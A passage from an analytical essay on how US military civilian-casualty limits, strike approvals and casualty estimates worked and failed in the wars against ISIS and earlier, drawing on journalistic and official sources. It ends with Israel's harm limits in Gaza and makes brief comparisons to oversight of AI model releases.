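The two figures for Afghanistan may describe different forces or stages of the campaign. The highest limit in the table was set for a war against a government, and the lowest for campaigns in which American leaders worried about losing local support. A retired officer told Military Times that the figure varied with the target's value and how sensitive local people were to a foreign military presence. The limits therefore reflected political judgements about each war, not a general measure of how much civilian harm is acceptable.

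### Was approval a formality?

These accounts include no refusals, but that doesn't show that the approvers signed whatever came to them. Planners may have redesigned or dropped the worst strikes because they didn't want to ask, so that only the cases easiest to defend reached Rumsfeld or Austin.

Moseley's figures, with 50 approvals in a row, make it very unlikely that Rumsfeld was inclined to refuse often, but he might still have refused occasionally. If he had a 3 percent chance of refusing each request, independently of the others, the chance of 50 straight approvals would be 0.97^50, or about 22 percent. If he had a 10 percent chance of refusing each one, it would be 0.9^50, or about half a percent.

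The CENTCOM official who spoke to Human Rights Watch gave the best evidence that planners changed strikes before sending them to an approver. Planning for the high-risk targets in Iraq began with more than 11,000 aim points, the exact places where bombs would land. Planners threw out many of these and found ways to reduce the harm from many others. In Syria, commanders knew by late 2014 which seven buildings in Raqqa ISIS used as its headquarters. A retired officer told Military Times that the buildings were lawful targets but commanders left them alone because civilians were too close.

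These examples show that people removed dangerous strikes early, but not that they did so because the strikes needed approval. The third of the five standard questions required planners to look for a less harmful method in any case, and military lawyers reviewed the plans. Some of the 11,000 aim points may also have had little military value.

The stricter near-certainty standard may have had a clearer effect. Dilanian reports that drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen fell steeply after Obama imposed it. But that standard prohibited strikes that failed to meet it, whereas commanders could seek approval for strikes above the NCV, so the fall is only weak evidence that a referral rule has the same effect.

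It is also hard to explain planners' restraint by fear of refusal, because they could learn from experience. An officer who had called Austin many times and always heard yes would have little reason to expect a no. Delay would still discourage requests, because a target could leave while the staff waited for an answer. But delay is a poor filter, since whether a strike goes ahead then depends on whether the target stays put rather than on whether the civilian harm is justified.

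Gersten's account suggests that CENTCOM's approval was a formality in the war against ISIS, at least for urgent requests. The evidence on Iraq in 2003 is more mixed. Planners clearly discarded or changed many strikes, but nobody has shown how often they did so because a strike would have needed Rumsfeld's approval.

The most useful record for distinguishing these explanations would be a log of every proposed strike, including those that planners withdrew, with the first and final casualty estimates and the reason for each change. If having to seek approval restrained planners, the log should include strikes that were first estimated above the limit and then redesigned or abandoned partly because of the approval requirement. If approval was a formality and had no effect on planning, strikes just above the limit should have gone forward about as readily as strikes just below it.

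If many estimates fell just under the limit, the reason would be unclear, because planners can lower an estimate either by moving a strike to a quieter hour or by changing an assumption. The log would have to record which input changed.

Changes in the limit offer another test. When the limit in part of Iraq rose from 0 to 10, strikes with estimates between 1 and 10 no longer needed higher approval. A jump in proposals for such strikes would suggest that the old requirement had held them back. Bombing figures in Military Times show 3,227 bombs in November 2015, more than twice as many as a year earlier. But the Pentagon had announced a more aggressive strategy that October, so the effect of the approval rules can't be separated out from the total. Comparing neighbouring city blocks with different limits on the same day would be better, though commanders probably raised the limit where the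 targets mattered most.

Finally, investigators could look at how approvers handled each request. An approver who asks for another day of surveillance, or allows a strike only at night, is exercising judgement even if they never refuse a request. Gersten doesn't describe Austin doing anything like this.

AI developers could keep such records with little effort. If a safety committee has approved every model put before it, the committee may be a formality, or staff may have delayed and modified risky models before it met. An outsider can't tell which from a list of approvals, but a file of the release plans that staff changed or withdrew, with their reasons, would help.

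### The removal of the number in 2018

The Pentagon dropped the NCV with little notice outside the military. When Defense Daily asked how the campaign against ISIS had changed targeting, the Pentagon listed the removal among its lessons. A spokesman, Mike Howard, said the military had not found the values "to be either effective or useful". He published no study to support this, and it isn't clear whether he meant that the NCV had failed to protect civilians, failed to help commanders, or both.

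Gersten's experience gives one possible reason. If a superior grants every request without discussion, asking takes time and changes nothing. That is a good argument against an approver who doesn't examine requests, but a less clear one against having a limit. The Pentagon could have kept the limit and required the approver to see the evidence behind the estimate.

Chris Woods, who directed Airwars, a British organisation that investigates civilian harm, defended the NCV, as did Holewinski, who valued the discussion it forced. Woods argued that soldiers on the ground meet the local population, while people who order air strikes are often cut off from it, and he thought a number made them consider who was there. He also told Defense Daily that there was "strong evidence" of better outcomes for civilians when the NCV was lower. The article gives no figures for this, and a simple comparison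 between campaigns would be misleading, since commanders tended to set low limits in wars where they had other reasons for restraint.

Gersten and David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, opposed fixed casualty limits from a commander's perspective. Gersten doubted that fixed numbers suit fast and confused fighting. Deptula argued that a zero limit prolonged the war, which gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

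A former senior military official told BuzzFeed News that if a president announces that US forces won't strike when civilians are present, enemy fighters will make sure to travel with women and children.

Deptula's and the former official's objections apply mainly to a limit of zero. The official's also applies mainly to a limit that the enemy knows about, and a classified limit of 10 would give ISIS much less guidance. Gersten's objection is broader, but his own account weakens it. He could get a higher limit with a phone call, and by his description he always did. The limit is unlikely to have stopped him from using his judgement in those cases, although it may have slowed him down.

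Garlasco, who had worked under the limit of 30 and later moved into civilian protection, came to doubt the NCV for a different reason. He argued that a limit serves little purpose if nobody can trust the estimate that staff compare with it. Woods agreed that the estimates were unproven but wanted to keep the limit as a safeguard, because he didn't think the military was good at checking its predictions and learning from its mistakes. He told Defense Daily that if it had been, he might have been more relaxed about losing the limit.

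Woods has the stronger argument if the alternative is no automatic referral. Even a rough estimate can identify some of the strikes that deserve a second look, provided someone then reviews them. But badly wrong estimates will send the wrong strikes up for approval, and only comparing predictions with results can answer Garlasco's doubt.

### The civilian harm programme

Garlasco told Defense Daily that "civilian harm mitigation" had replaced the NCV. He meant a cycle of training, planning, tracking and investigating casualties, compensating victims and changing tactics. This covers far more than a casualty limit did, but he did not describe any step in which a risky strike goes to a more senior officer. The cycle could improve the estimate and the record, two of the five parts of a risk gate, without establishing who must approve what.

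Austin, who by Gersten's account had granted every request, became defense secretary in 2021. Under him, Pentagon officials and outside advocates discussed whether to bring back the NCV or adopt a measure without a number. Holewinski expected little from the policy the Pentagon was then preparing. She thought it would deal mostly with investigations and payments after harm had happened.

In 2022 Austin issued a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, and Congress established a centre of excellence to support it. The centre supports military commands directly. Finkelstein (2025), in *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm*, traces the effort to 2017, when James Mattis, Defense Secretary in the first Trump administration, ordered a review of civilian casualties. She does not describe a return to a numerical limit.

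On 20 February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an 8 percent cut to programmes outside 17 priorities, with particular attention to "non-lethal" ones. By early March the plan and its centre had been marked for elimination, according to Finkelstein, a law professor whose own centre had contributed unpaid research to the programme. She quotes a critic who argued that the programme went beyond what international law requires and restricted soldiers too much. Finkelstein replied that failed strikes waste munitions, put American troops at risk and create new enemies. She wanted the military to aim for "precision lethality" and thought studying civilian harm would help.

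The critic's complaint resembles Deptula's objection to a limit of zero, but Finkelstein describes a programme that did research, training and support. Closing it would by itself leave the same officers making the decisions, but with fewer people to tell them that an estimate was unreliable or to notice that a type of strike kept going wrong.

Finkelstein was writing on 5 March 2025, before any closure. Congress had written the centre into federal law, so abolishing it permanently would presumably take another act of Congress, though the Pentagon could cut its staff and budget much sooner. Hegseth had also complained that the rules of engagement, in which presidents and defense secretaries set the approval tiers, were too restrictive. This suggests that he wanted commanders to have more freedom, but it does not establish which officer may now approve a strike with a high casualty estimate.

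## Did the estimates match the deaths that followed?

The US military does not appear to have systematically compared its casualty estimates with the deaths that followed, so Garlasco's doubt about them remains unresolved. Investigators who visited strike sites found that several of the deadliest strikes had gone ahead because planners expected no civilian deaths.

### What calibration would take

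Predictions of harm are calibrated if, over many cases, they match the harm that later occurs. If 200 strikes each had an estimate of three civilian casualties, we would expect about 600 civilians to be killed or injured in total. A single strike is weak evidence of calibration either way, because an estimate of three can be reasonable even if nobody happens to be home.

Checking the estimates against actual deaths requires a stored prediction for each strike, an investigation on the ground afterwards, and a comparison over many strikes. Investigators also have to visit the sites of strikes that nobody complained about, or they will miss the ones that left no one able to complain. A few hundred visits can be enough. If investigators visited 300 randomly chosen sites and found no civilian casualties at any of them, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all strikes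 caused such casualties, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05.

The military had some of what it needed to check its estimates. Analysts were supposed to record their assumptions in the target's file, and according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff the method rests on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. But testing the parts of a method doesn't establish that its final predictions are right. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the non-profit research group CNA, co-wrote a 2010 study for the Joint Staff that called for validating the method with real-world data. In 2018, he and a co-author wrote in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". They pointed out that a calibration study might also find estimates that were too high, and that correcting those would give commanders more freedom.

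In 2021 Defense Daily asked the Pentagon about the software analysts use for their estimates. Mike Howard, a spokesman, replied that it was "generally not practical" to produce statistics isolating one tool's effect on civilian casualties, because many other things affect casualties, including what the enemy does. Lewis strongly disagreed. He said such statistics were practical, and that they were necessary because he had seen predicted damage differ from actual damage.

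Howard answered a question about how many more civilians would have died without the software, and he had a point that this is hard to know. Calibration can be checked without isolating the software's effect, because it only requires comparing the estimates with the deaths that followed.

Experience in Afghanistan also supports Lewis. *Lesson from Mosul and Raqqa*, his written evidence to the UK Parliament, describes how he kept receiving casualty data from the NATO-led force there after the 2010 study. In early 2011 he noticed that several types of operation had become riskier for civilians. The force changed how it carried them out, and the trend quickly reversed. He was comparing results over time rather than predictions with results, but this required much of the same record-keeping, and staff managed it during a war. The force also had troops on the ground who could investigate. Garlasco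 told Defense Daily that those investigations stopped in 2015.

Asked why nobody had calibrated the method, Lewis told Defense Daily that no one in the Pentagon was responsible for such work and that it had no dedicated funding. The 2022 action plan could have changed that. It included a data platform, due on 1 October 2025, that would have stored standardised reports of civilian harm to compare with the estimates. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Army had stopped funding the platform and that it was not delivered. It also found that the plan's steering committee had not met since December 2024 and that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives. The Joint Staff disputed parts of this, saying that one objective was complete and that the department was still meeting its legal duties.

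The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, still reports to Congress each year on civilian casualties. Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 cost an estimated $2,450, too little to fund many site visits. No calibration study appears to have become public since Lewis called for one.

### The favourable figures

The law professor Gregory McNeal reports the best results for the method. In *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, he writes that less than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the process caused collateral damage. When damage did occur, the cause was a failure of positive identification in 70 percent of cases and a weapon malfunction in 22 percent. In the other 8 percent, a commander had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate.

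McNeal relied on public documents and interviews, so his figures presumably include only harm that someone had noticed and recorded. They also cover only planned strikes. Azmat Khan's *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (New York Times, 2021) reported that most strikes against the Islamic State were dynamic. A rate below 1 percent could mean that the process worked very well on the strikes it was designed for, or that few people looked for the damage.

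A casualty limit can send a strike to a higher approver only if someone expects casualties. If McNeal's breakdown of causes is right, someone expected them in about one harmful strike in twelve. This weakens the case for relying on a limit, though the limit may also have prevented some strikes that his figures don't include.

The coalition fighting ISIS published an even lower rate. It said that 0.35 percent of its 28,198 strikes between August 2014 and October 2017, or about 99 strikes, had led to a credible report of civilian casualties. It put the deaths at 801 or more. But Boise State Public Radio's *Coalition Strikes Killed More Than 800 Civilians In Fight Against ISIS* reports that 695 cases were still open. If all of them had proved credible and each had involved a separate strike, the rate would have been 2.8 percent, eight times as high. Neither rate includes strikes whose civilian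 casualties nobody reported.

### What reporters found at the sites

In 2017 the New York Times Magazine published an investigation by Khan and Anand Gopal of strikes in Iraq. At the time, the coalition acknowledged 466 civilian deaths in the country. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, writes in *The American People Need to Know More About the Costs* that Khan and Gopal found a much higher toll.

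Stephen Renner, a professor at the Air War College, gives details of the sample in his rebuttal, *Response to The New York Times' "Civilian Casualty Files"*. He says that Khan's team visited the sites of 103 air strikes and found some evidence of civilian casualties at one-fifth of them. He attributes these numbers to Khan's 2021 articles, but they fit the 2017 investigation better, because at most of the sites in Iraq and Syria that she describes in 2021, the military had already accepted that civilians were harmed.

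One strike in five is far above the coalition's one in 286. Renner objects that 103 sites are few beside the more than 118,000 munitions that coalition aircraft used through 2019. But if the sites were typical, 21 harmful strikes out of 103 would point to a true rate of roughly 13 to 28 percent, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap between that and 0.35 percent. A stronger objection is that the sites weren't typical, because reporters could more easily find strikes in towns than strikes on fighters in open desert. The one-in-five rate therefore should not be applied to the whole campaign. Even so, the coalition's figure could be right only if a very large number of strikes elsewhere were harmless.

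Renner also argues that readers should judge the air war against the brutality of ISIS, which ruled 10 million people at its height. That is relevant to whether the deaths were justified, but not to whether anyone predicted them.

For the 2021 articles, Khan used the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The Times sued for them and received 1,311 of at least 2,866. In 216 of those it received, the military had judged the report credible. Reporters visited 60 sites from the credible cases and about three dozen where the military had rejected the report or not yet assessed it. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact place and people who had been there, and they checked names against death certificates and hospital records.

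These sites help show how complete the official counts were, but not how often strikes harmed civilians, because Khan chose them from reported incidents. About 37 percent of the credible cases began with an on-the-ground investigation by journalists or a non-governmental organisation, and in those the military's death tolls roughly matched the outside counts. In the other cases, Khan found nearly twice as many civilian deaths as the military had acknowledged.

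### Why the totals differ

Airwars, the British monitoring group, has consistently counted several times as many deaths as the coalition has. The New Arab reported the figures for Raqqa in 2018, and Responsible Statecraft's *US quietly releases new report on civilian casualties* gave later totals in early 2022.

| What they counted | Coalition | Airwars | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in Iraq and Syria, August 2014 to October 2017 | At least 801 | At least 5,961 | Boise State Public Radio |
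| Deaths in Raqqa, 2017 | 32, with cases still open | 1,400 | The New Arab |
| Deaths in Iraq and Syria, 2014 to early 2022 | At least 1,437 | 8,192 to 13,243 | Responsible Statecraft |
| Deaths in 68 cases that the coalition reviewed together | 18 | 45 to 166 | Responsible Statecraft |

The last row is the most informative because both organisations examined the same incidents. The coalition found 10 of the 68 cases credible, rejected 53 and set aside 5 as duplicates.

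Much of the gap comes from how the coalition used the word "credible". It called a report credible if the strike had more likely than not caused a civilian casualty. It labelled the rest "non-credible", which could mean only that there wasn't enough information, not that the report was false. When the coalition calculated its 0.35 percent, it counted such a case the same as a strike that had harmed no one.

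Staff could also reject a report because they searched in the wrong place. After reports of a strike on a funeral in West Mosul in January 2017, an officer checked the strike logs for the nearest cemetery, found nothing and closed the case. Khan found that the mourners had gathered at the dead man's house, as is customary, and that 11 people had died there.

The coalition said it interviewed witnesses and examined sites where possible. But in the 1,311 assessments Khan read, investigators had visited a site once and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice. Captain Bill Urban, a CENTCOM spokesman, said investigators might be unable to reach sites in hostile territory. Garlasco, responding to a similar point, said he had investigated air strikes in dangerous areas for the United Nations, and that if the UN could do it, the Pentagon could too. Donatella Rovera of Amnesty International said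 in The World's *Pentagon's civilian death count was off by a factor of 10* (2019) that the coalition mostly waited for groups like hers to do the work.

Lewis thinks independent totals tend to be too high, just as military ones tend to be too low, though he doesn't treat the two errors as equally large in every case. He wrote that Britain's claim of a single civilian casualty in more than 1,700 strikes "strains credulity". The totals differ partly because people disagree over who counts as a civilian. Lewis and Vavrichek note in *Rethinking the Drone War* (2016) that under international humanitarian law a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so a unit that assumes the men in a building are fighters will report fewer civilian deaths from the same strike.

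Checking whether the estimates were calibrated requires only a reliable count of civilian deaths for a fair sample of strikes, not the total. Colonel Thomas Veale, a coalition spokesman, said in 2018 that "no one will ever know" how many civilians the coalition had killed, and he may be right about the total.

Official counts that are too low would also distort any calibration that relied on them. On 6 January 2017 the United States bombed a house in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul that it believed was a headquarters for foreign ISIS fighters. Planners expected no civilian casualties. An 82-second video taken afterwards showed none, so the military rejected the reports of deaths. In September 2020, after years of requests from the Times, the Pentagon acknowledged that the strike had killed 16 civilians. A database that used the military's original finding would have recorded the estimate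 as exactly right, with zero casualties expected and zero observed.

The estimate and the check on it both relied on aerial observation, so they had the same blind spots. An AI developer could make this mistake by judging its risk forecasts only against the misuse that its own monitoring detects. If the monitoring missed some misuse, the forecasts would look more accurate than they were.

### The Mosul strike of 17 March 2017

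The strike in West Mosul was the deadliest for civilians that the United States has acknowledged in the war against ISIS. The two snipers were firing from a building in the al-Jadidah neighbourhood, within 65 metres of Iraqi counterterrorism troops. Defense Daily describes documents CENTCOM released in 2020, in which Brigadier General Richardson explained why planners had made no quick casualty estimate just before the strike. He said that the threat to the troops was immediate and that earlier observation of civilian routines had indicated civilians were unlikely to be inside.

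That observation was out of date or wrong, and planners had no video from the previous two days to check it against. Khan reports an official toll of at least 103 civilians from the bomb and the ISIS explosives it set off, and Lewis reports 105. Brigadier General Isler, who investigated the strike, recommended changes in tactics to protect civilians trapped in this way.

John Emery, a scholar who has written about algorithms and targeted killing, told Defense Daily that the United States had acted negligently. He thought the planners had assumed away a high risk to civilians that their own earlier assessment had identified and that anyone should expect in a city. The conflicting information that CENTCOM received partly supports this. Richardson didn't know about the civilians, but the United States may still have been negligent, depending on whether two days without video should have made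 him doubt the earlier observation.

Nobody applied the casualty formula to this strike, so the strike can't be used to test it. But a full calculation might not have helped. An analyst who believed the building was almost empty would have entered close to zero occupants, and would have left out the explosives in any case.

### Wrong inputs, omitted effects and misidentified targets

An estimate can fail because someone enters a wrong number, because the method leaves out a cause of death, or because staff misidentify the target. The Mosul estimate failed in the first two ways but not the third, since the snipers were real.

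Wrong inputs did the most harm at the sites Khan's team visited. Failure to detect civilians was a factor in 37 percent of the credible cases there and in nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. Analysts sometimes decided that no civilians were present after watching as little as 11 seconds of video. They also misunderstood how people behave in a war. According to some records, residents would leave their homes when they heard aircraft, but neighbours often crowded into one house for safety, where drones could not see them.

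Crowding can make even a well-calibrated population table wrong about individual houses. If the families from ten houses shelter in one of them, the village average is still correct, but the estimate is far too high for the nine empty houses and far too low for the tenth.

Old data can have the same effect. Garlasco said his team used historical census figures for Iraq in 2003. Sometimes the right information existed but didn't reach the commander. Lewis told Defense Daily that in a set of drone strikes he studied in 2011, an operator or analyst knew that civilians were present, but the commander who decided to fire never heard about it.

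The most serious omitted effect is the secondary explosion. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, relying on an American estimate of no civilian deaths. The factory blew up with a shock wave visible more than 750 feet away, and as many as 70 people died, many of them displaced families living in abandoned buildings nearby. Secondary explosions caused nearly a third of the civilian casualties the military acknowledged and half of those at the sites Khan's team visited. She judged that in at least half of the strikes that caused secondary explosions at those sites, planners could have foreseen the blast from the type of target.

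In more than half of the credible cases, people walked or drove into the area after the weapon was launched, but they accounted for only 10 percent of the acknowledged casualties. Although this was the most common problem, explosions caused far more casualties.

Calibration could reduce both kinds of error. Analysts could correct a population table that was regularly too low, or add an allowance for explosions at weapons factories. Misidentification is harder to correct, because the formula assumes that the target is genuine.

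The footnote on operational feedback in the Joint Chiefs' instruction attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentification, and McNeal's figure is 70 percent. But the records Khan obtained suggest that misidentification was involved in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites her team visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

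The 4 percent figure is probably far too low. The unit that carried out a strike often investigated it too, usually from the same video, and a unit that has mistaken villagers for fighters will tend to record them as dead fighters. In July 2016, special operations forces reported killing 85 ISIS fighters near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. A military investigation concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have been among the dead. Khan's team documented more than 120 dead villagers, who had been sheltering in four houses, and survivors said ISIS had not been near any of the houses. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs, Lewis and a colleague had warned that the military should be expected to undercount misidentifications systematically when it had few troops on the ground.

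Even by Khan's higher figures, misidentification caused less of the civilian harm she found in the war against ISIS than failure to detect civilians did. The footnote and McNeal describe earlier operations, and McNeal covers only planned ones. The two errors are also hard to separate, since staff who fail to see a family in a house may be readier to believe that it is a headquarters. The evidence supports calling misidentification a major cause of civilian harm, and the one that the casualty estimate was least able to reveal.

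Suppose 1,000 strikes each have a casualty estimate of zero, but 20 of them hit family homes by mistake, causing six casualties each. The average is 120 ÷ 1,000 = 0.12 casualties per strike. Calibration would reveal that average, but if analysts added 0.12 to every estimate, a commander still wouldn't know which 20 strikes to stop. If the analysts then rounded up, as the method requires, every estimate would become 1, and under a limit of zero all 1,000 strikes would go to a higher approver.

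A better remedy is to have someone challenge the identification itself. In November 2016 a task force bombed a compound north of Raqqa that it believed was an explosives factory, partly because it took white bags for ammonium nitrate and a flash for a secondary explosion. Reviewers later found no ammonium nitrate, decided the flash was a reflection from a nearby building, and concluded from six months of images that the compound was more likely a cotton gin. Each clue had seemed to confirm what the task force already believed, and Captain Urban accepted that this kind of confirmation bias was "a real concern".

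The 2022 action plan called for red teams, independent groups that look for other explanations of the evidence before a strike. In 2023, the Army reopened a school to train them. By 2025, according to the DoD Inspector General, the Army had stopped paying for the instructors.

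## How was the process bypassed or reduced to routine?

A casualty limit restrains only strikes that go through the approval process, and only if their casualty estimates are honest. In Syria, an American unit reportedly avoided most of the checks by calling its strikes self-defence. In Gaza after October 2023, Israeli officers described limits so high and target lists so long that some reviews took about 20 seconds.

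### Calling a strike self-defence

Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell that chose targets and directed aircraft to them. It worked around the clock from 2014 to 2019, at times with fewer than 20 people, as part of Task Force 9, the special operations unit in charge of the ground offensive in Syria. Most of what is publicly known about the cell comes from the New York Times article *Civilian Deaths Mounted as Secret Unit Pounded ISIS* (Philipps, Schmitt and Mazzetti, 2021). Its main sources were four current and former officials who had dealt with the cell on hundreds of strikes.

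Early in the campaign, when only senior generals could approve strikes, 74 percent of flights returned without dropping a weapon. Townsend delegated approval in late 2016. A senior official said the decision within Task Force 9 then effectively fell to the senior enlisted soldier on shift, usually a sergeant first class or a master sergeant.

Before an offensive strike, the cell still had to identify the enemy and check for civilians, which often meant hours of drone surveillance. Strikes to protect allied troops from imminent danger had far fewer restrictions. Two former members of the task force said that the cell began to claim self-defence for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting. One of them said the cell reasoned that if the rules let it hit a target on the front line, it could hit the same kind of target 100 miles away, because that target might one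 day reach the front. On this reading, almost any enemy fighter is an imminent threat and can be struck without the stricter procedure. Two officers said the classified rules had warned against using self-defence in this way.

The only published figure comes from an article by Philipps and Schmitt a month earlier. An Air Force officer who had reviewed the task force's strikes told the reporters that by late 2018 it claimed self-defence for about 80 percent of them. The figure covers the whole task force and depends on one person's account. A high share doesn't prove misuse, since a unit supporting troops in heavy fighting might need many defensive strikes.

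Better evidence comes from a spreadsheet in which Air Force lawyers in Qatar recorded the task force's justifications and compared them with drone footage. According to an officer who saw the data, the task force appeared to be adding details that would make a strike legal but weren't in the footage, such as a man with a gun. Officers in Qatar suspected that the logs were misleading but didn't think they could prove it.

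CENTCOM declined to comment on Talon Anvil. Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread pattern of reckless strikes. Another senior official conceded that the meaning of "imminent threat" was extremely subjective and had led to some bad strikes, but said these were rare.

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who had directed air strikes, replied in detail in *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), published by the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute. Bryant argues that self-defence has no distance limit. The standing rules of engagement cover an attack or an imminent threat of one, including against allied forces. Armed trucks closing in on allied troops can meet that test from miles away. The procedures for planned strikes can take hours, days or weeks, which is too slow for troops under fire. He adds that a senior officer always approved each strike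 or delegated the decision to a subordinate commander. He also cites a 2018 military review, which found that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties".

Bryant is right that distance alone proves nothing, but his examples involve enemies who are preparing or organising attacks, while the former task force member described targets that might matter one day. Bryant also doesn't discuss the lawyers' comparison of logs with video. The finding on delegation concerns who approved the strikes, not how staff labelled them. Lewis, who worked on the 2018 review, told the New York Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose every year the cell operated and was 10 times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. His comparison doesn't show how much the self-defence label contributed, because the two wars differed in many other ways.

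An AI developer could create the same loophole by letting "minor updates" skip its full set of tests. Staff in a hurry would then have a reason to call a new model a minor update.

### The Baghuz strike

On 18 March 2019, five days before ISIS lost its last territory, Task Force 9 called in an air strike on a camp near the Syrian town of Baghuz. The task force logged the strike as self-defence. Staff in Qatar watching a high-definition drone feed had seen a crowd of women and children by the river bank. About 70 people were killed, according to an initial assessment.

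CENTCOM first acknowledged the strike in November 2021, after the New York Times sent CENTCOM its findings. Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) reprints CENTCOM's account with critical notes. According to CENTCOM, as many as 200 ISIS fighters attacked before dawn, and after 10 a.m. an allied Syrian position was in danger of being overrun. The Syrian fighters reported that the area was clear of civilians, and the nearest American troops said they could see none. The task force's own drone had only a standard-definition camera. A military investigation concluded that the bombing was legitimate self-defence and had killed at least 16 fighters and four civilians. Investigators could not determine whether more than 60 other casualties were fighters or civilians, because the video showed several armed women and at least one armed child.

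People who viewed the high-definition footage gave Philipps and Schmitt a different description. They saw two or three men with rifles near the crowd, and none of them appeared to be fighting. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in Qatar, reported a possible war crime that day. He later told Senate staff that a unit had intentionally made false entries in its strike log.

The task force didn't know that the better drone was overhead, and the staff in Qatar didn't know that a strike was coming. Philipps and Schmitt attribute this to the task force's secrecy. The investigation recommended high-definition video for similar strikes and a rule that the strike cell coordinate with any coalition surveillance aircraft in the area. CENTCOM said it had adopted both. Just Security's commentary points out that CENTCOM was in effect admitting that such checks were feasible even for self-defence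 strikes.

If the Syrian allies were under attack, as CENTCOM maintains, the Baghuz strike is weaker evidence of false labelling than the lawyers' spreadsheet. It better supports the conclusion that the emergency procedure left out a check that might have taken very little time, which was to ask whether anyone had a better picture of the target. An urgent decision may leave no time for a full casualty estimate, but it can still leave time for that question.

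### Exemptions within the rules

Other strikes skipped the full estimate through exemptions, without anyone stretching a definition. One exemption was for direct-fire weapons, including machine guns, tank guns, and aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reasoned that the danger to civilians from these weapons comes from where the rounds land, not from the explosive force of a warhead. The law of war still applied to their use. The other exemption was for the "degraded" field estimates, which typically left out the refined analysis of level 4.

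Both exemptions have sensible reasons behind them, but they can cover much of a war. Most strikes against ISIS were dynamic, and Khan reports that pre-planned ones became less common over time. In a dynamic strike, staff could replace the full estimate with an impromptu look at a video feed. Nobody has published how often they did so, but staff may well have applied the full five-level method to only a minority of strikes.

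A chat log from East Mosul on 13 January 2017 shows how little a quick check could involve. The crew reported an armed man on a rooftop, who fired and was joined by two others. They typed in how many men, women and children they had seen at a nearby building (the Pentagon has redacted the figure), and the controller cleared the attack. Three families were sheltering in the building, an abandoned school. ISIS had ordered at least one of the families to move there.

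### Choosing the inputs

Even when staff do make an estimate, they can change the result through their assumptions. In March 2017, according to a former Air Force intelligence officer, a Talon Anvil operator told analysts that all civilians had fled the Syrian town of Karama and that anyone left was an enemy fighter. The operator wanted plenty of targets so that the drone could use all its weapons. That assumption sets expected civilian casualties at zero for every building in the town before anyone has looked at it. The drone then bombed a building that a tip had identified as a training centre. The analysts counted 23 people dead or severely wounded and 30 lightly wounded, and judged them very likely to be civilians. A special operations official acknowledged strikes on the town on 8 March, but said they had killed 16 fighters and no civilians.

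The same former officer said the cell pressed analysts to report weapons that weren't there, and asked for a different analyst if the first one refused. He and a former task force member also said the cell began turning drone cameras away from targets shortly before impact. If they are right, the cell manipulated both the evidence for strikes and the evidence investigators would need afterwards. Both had first-hand knowledge, but the footage and chat logs that could confirm their accounts are classified.

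The definition of a civilian can change a count even more than a false report can. At Baghuz, there were more than 60 casualties that CENTCOM could not classify as civilians or fighters. Just Security notes that in 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence counted people as non-combatants when there was too little evidence that they were fighters. The Pentagon counts someone as a civilian only if the evidence makes that more likely than not. The civilian toll at Baghuz would be more than 64 under the intelligence rule but could stay at four under the Pentagon's. Choosing between these rules is a policy decision and needn't involve dishonesty, but the Pentagon's rule makes a unit's record look better when the evidence is poor.

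Staff can also correct an estimate honestly but not far enough. Before a strike on a house in the Al Tanak neighbourhood of West Mosul in 2017, observers saw three children on the roof. The plan went back to the targeting team for further evaluation, and the next day's casualty worksheet included three children. Observers then thought they saw signs of weapons production, and the strike went ahead. Neighbours told Khan that it had killed 11 members of one family. The worksheet included the children seen on camera but apparently made no allowance for relatives indoors.

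There is much less evidence that anyone manipulated the numbers in the casualty formula itself. An analyst might lower an estimate by treating nearby buildings as the stronger type, and a slightly different population density could change who had to approve a strike, as in the earlier worked example. But no published investigation appears to have caught an analyst adjusting these inputs to stay under a limit.

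### Israel's limits in Gaza

The Israeli military also uses expected civilian harm to decide who may approve a strike. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes an order the military issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led attackers stormed into southern Israel. The attackers killed up to 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each, even when the targets were the lowest-ranking fighters at home with their families. Kingsley and his colleagues at the New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and verified the orders with officers who knew their content.

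A senior officer said in an interview that the leadership believed Israel's existence was at risk. According to an account of the interview by Ynet, an Israeli news site, he said that carrying out thousands of strikes in a short time meant moving approval down from senior command.

Israeli rules set four levels of risk to civilians. Level Zero allows none, and Levels One, Two and Three allow up to 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. Level Three became the standard on 7 October. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) had reported similar limits eight months before Kingsley's article, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

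| Period | Target | Civilians at risk per strike | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Mainly senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers | Often 0, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| From 7 October 2023 | Fighters of any rank and military sites | Up to 20 | Kingsley |
| First weeks of the war | Junior fighters | Up to 15 or 20, with a temporary cut to 5 | +972 Magazine |
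| From 5 November 2023 | Low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat | Up to 10 without special permission | Kingsley |
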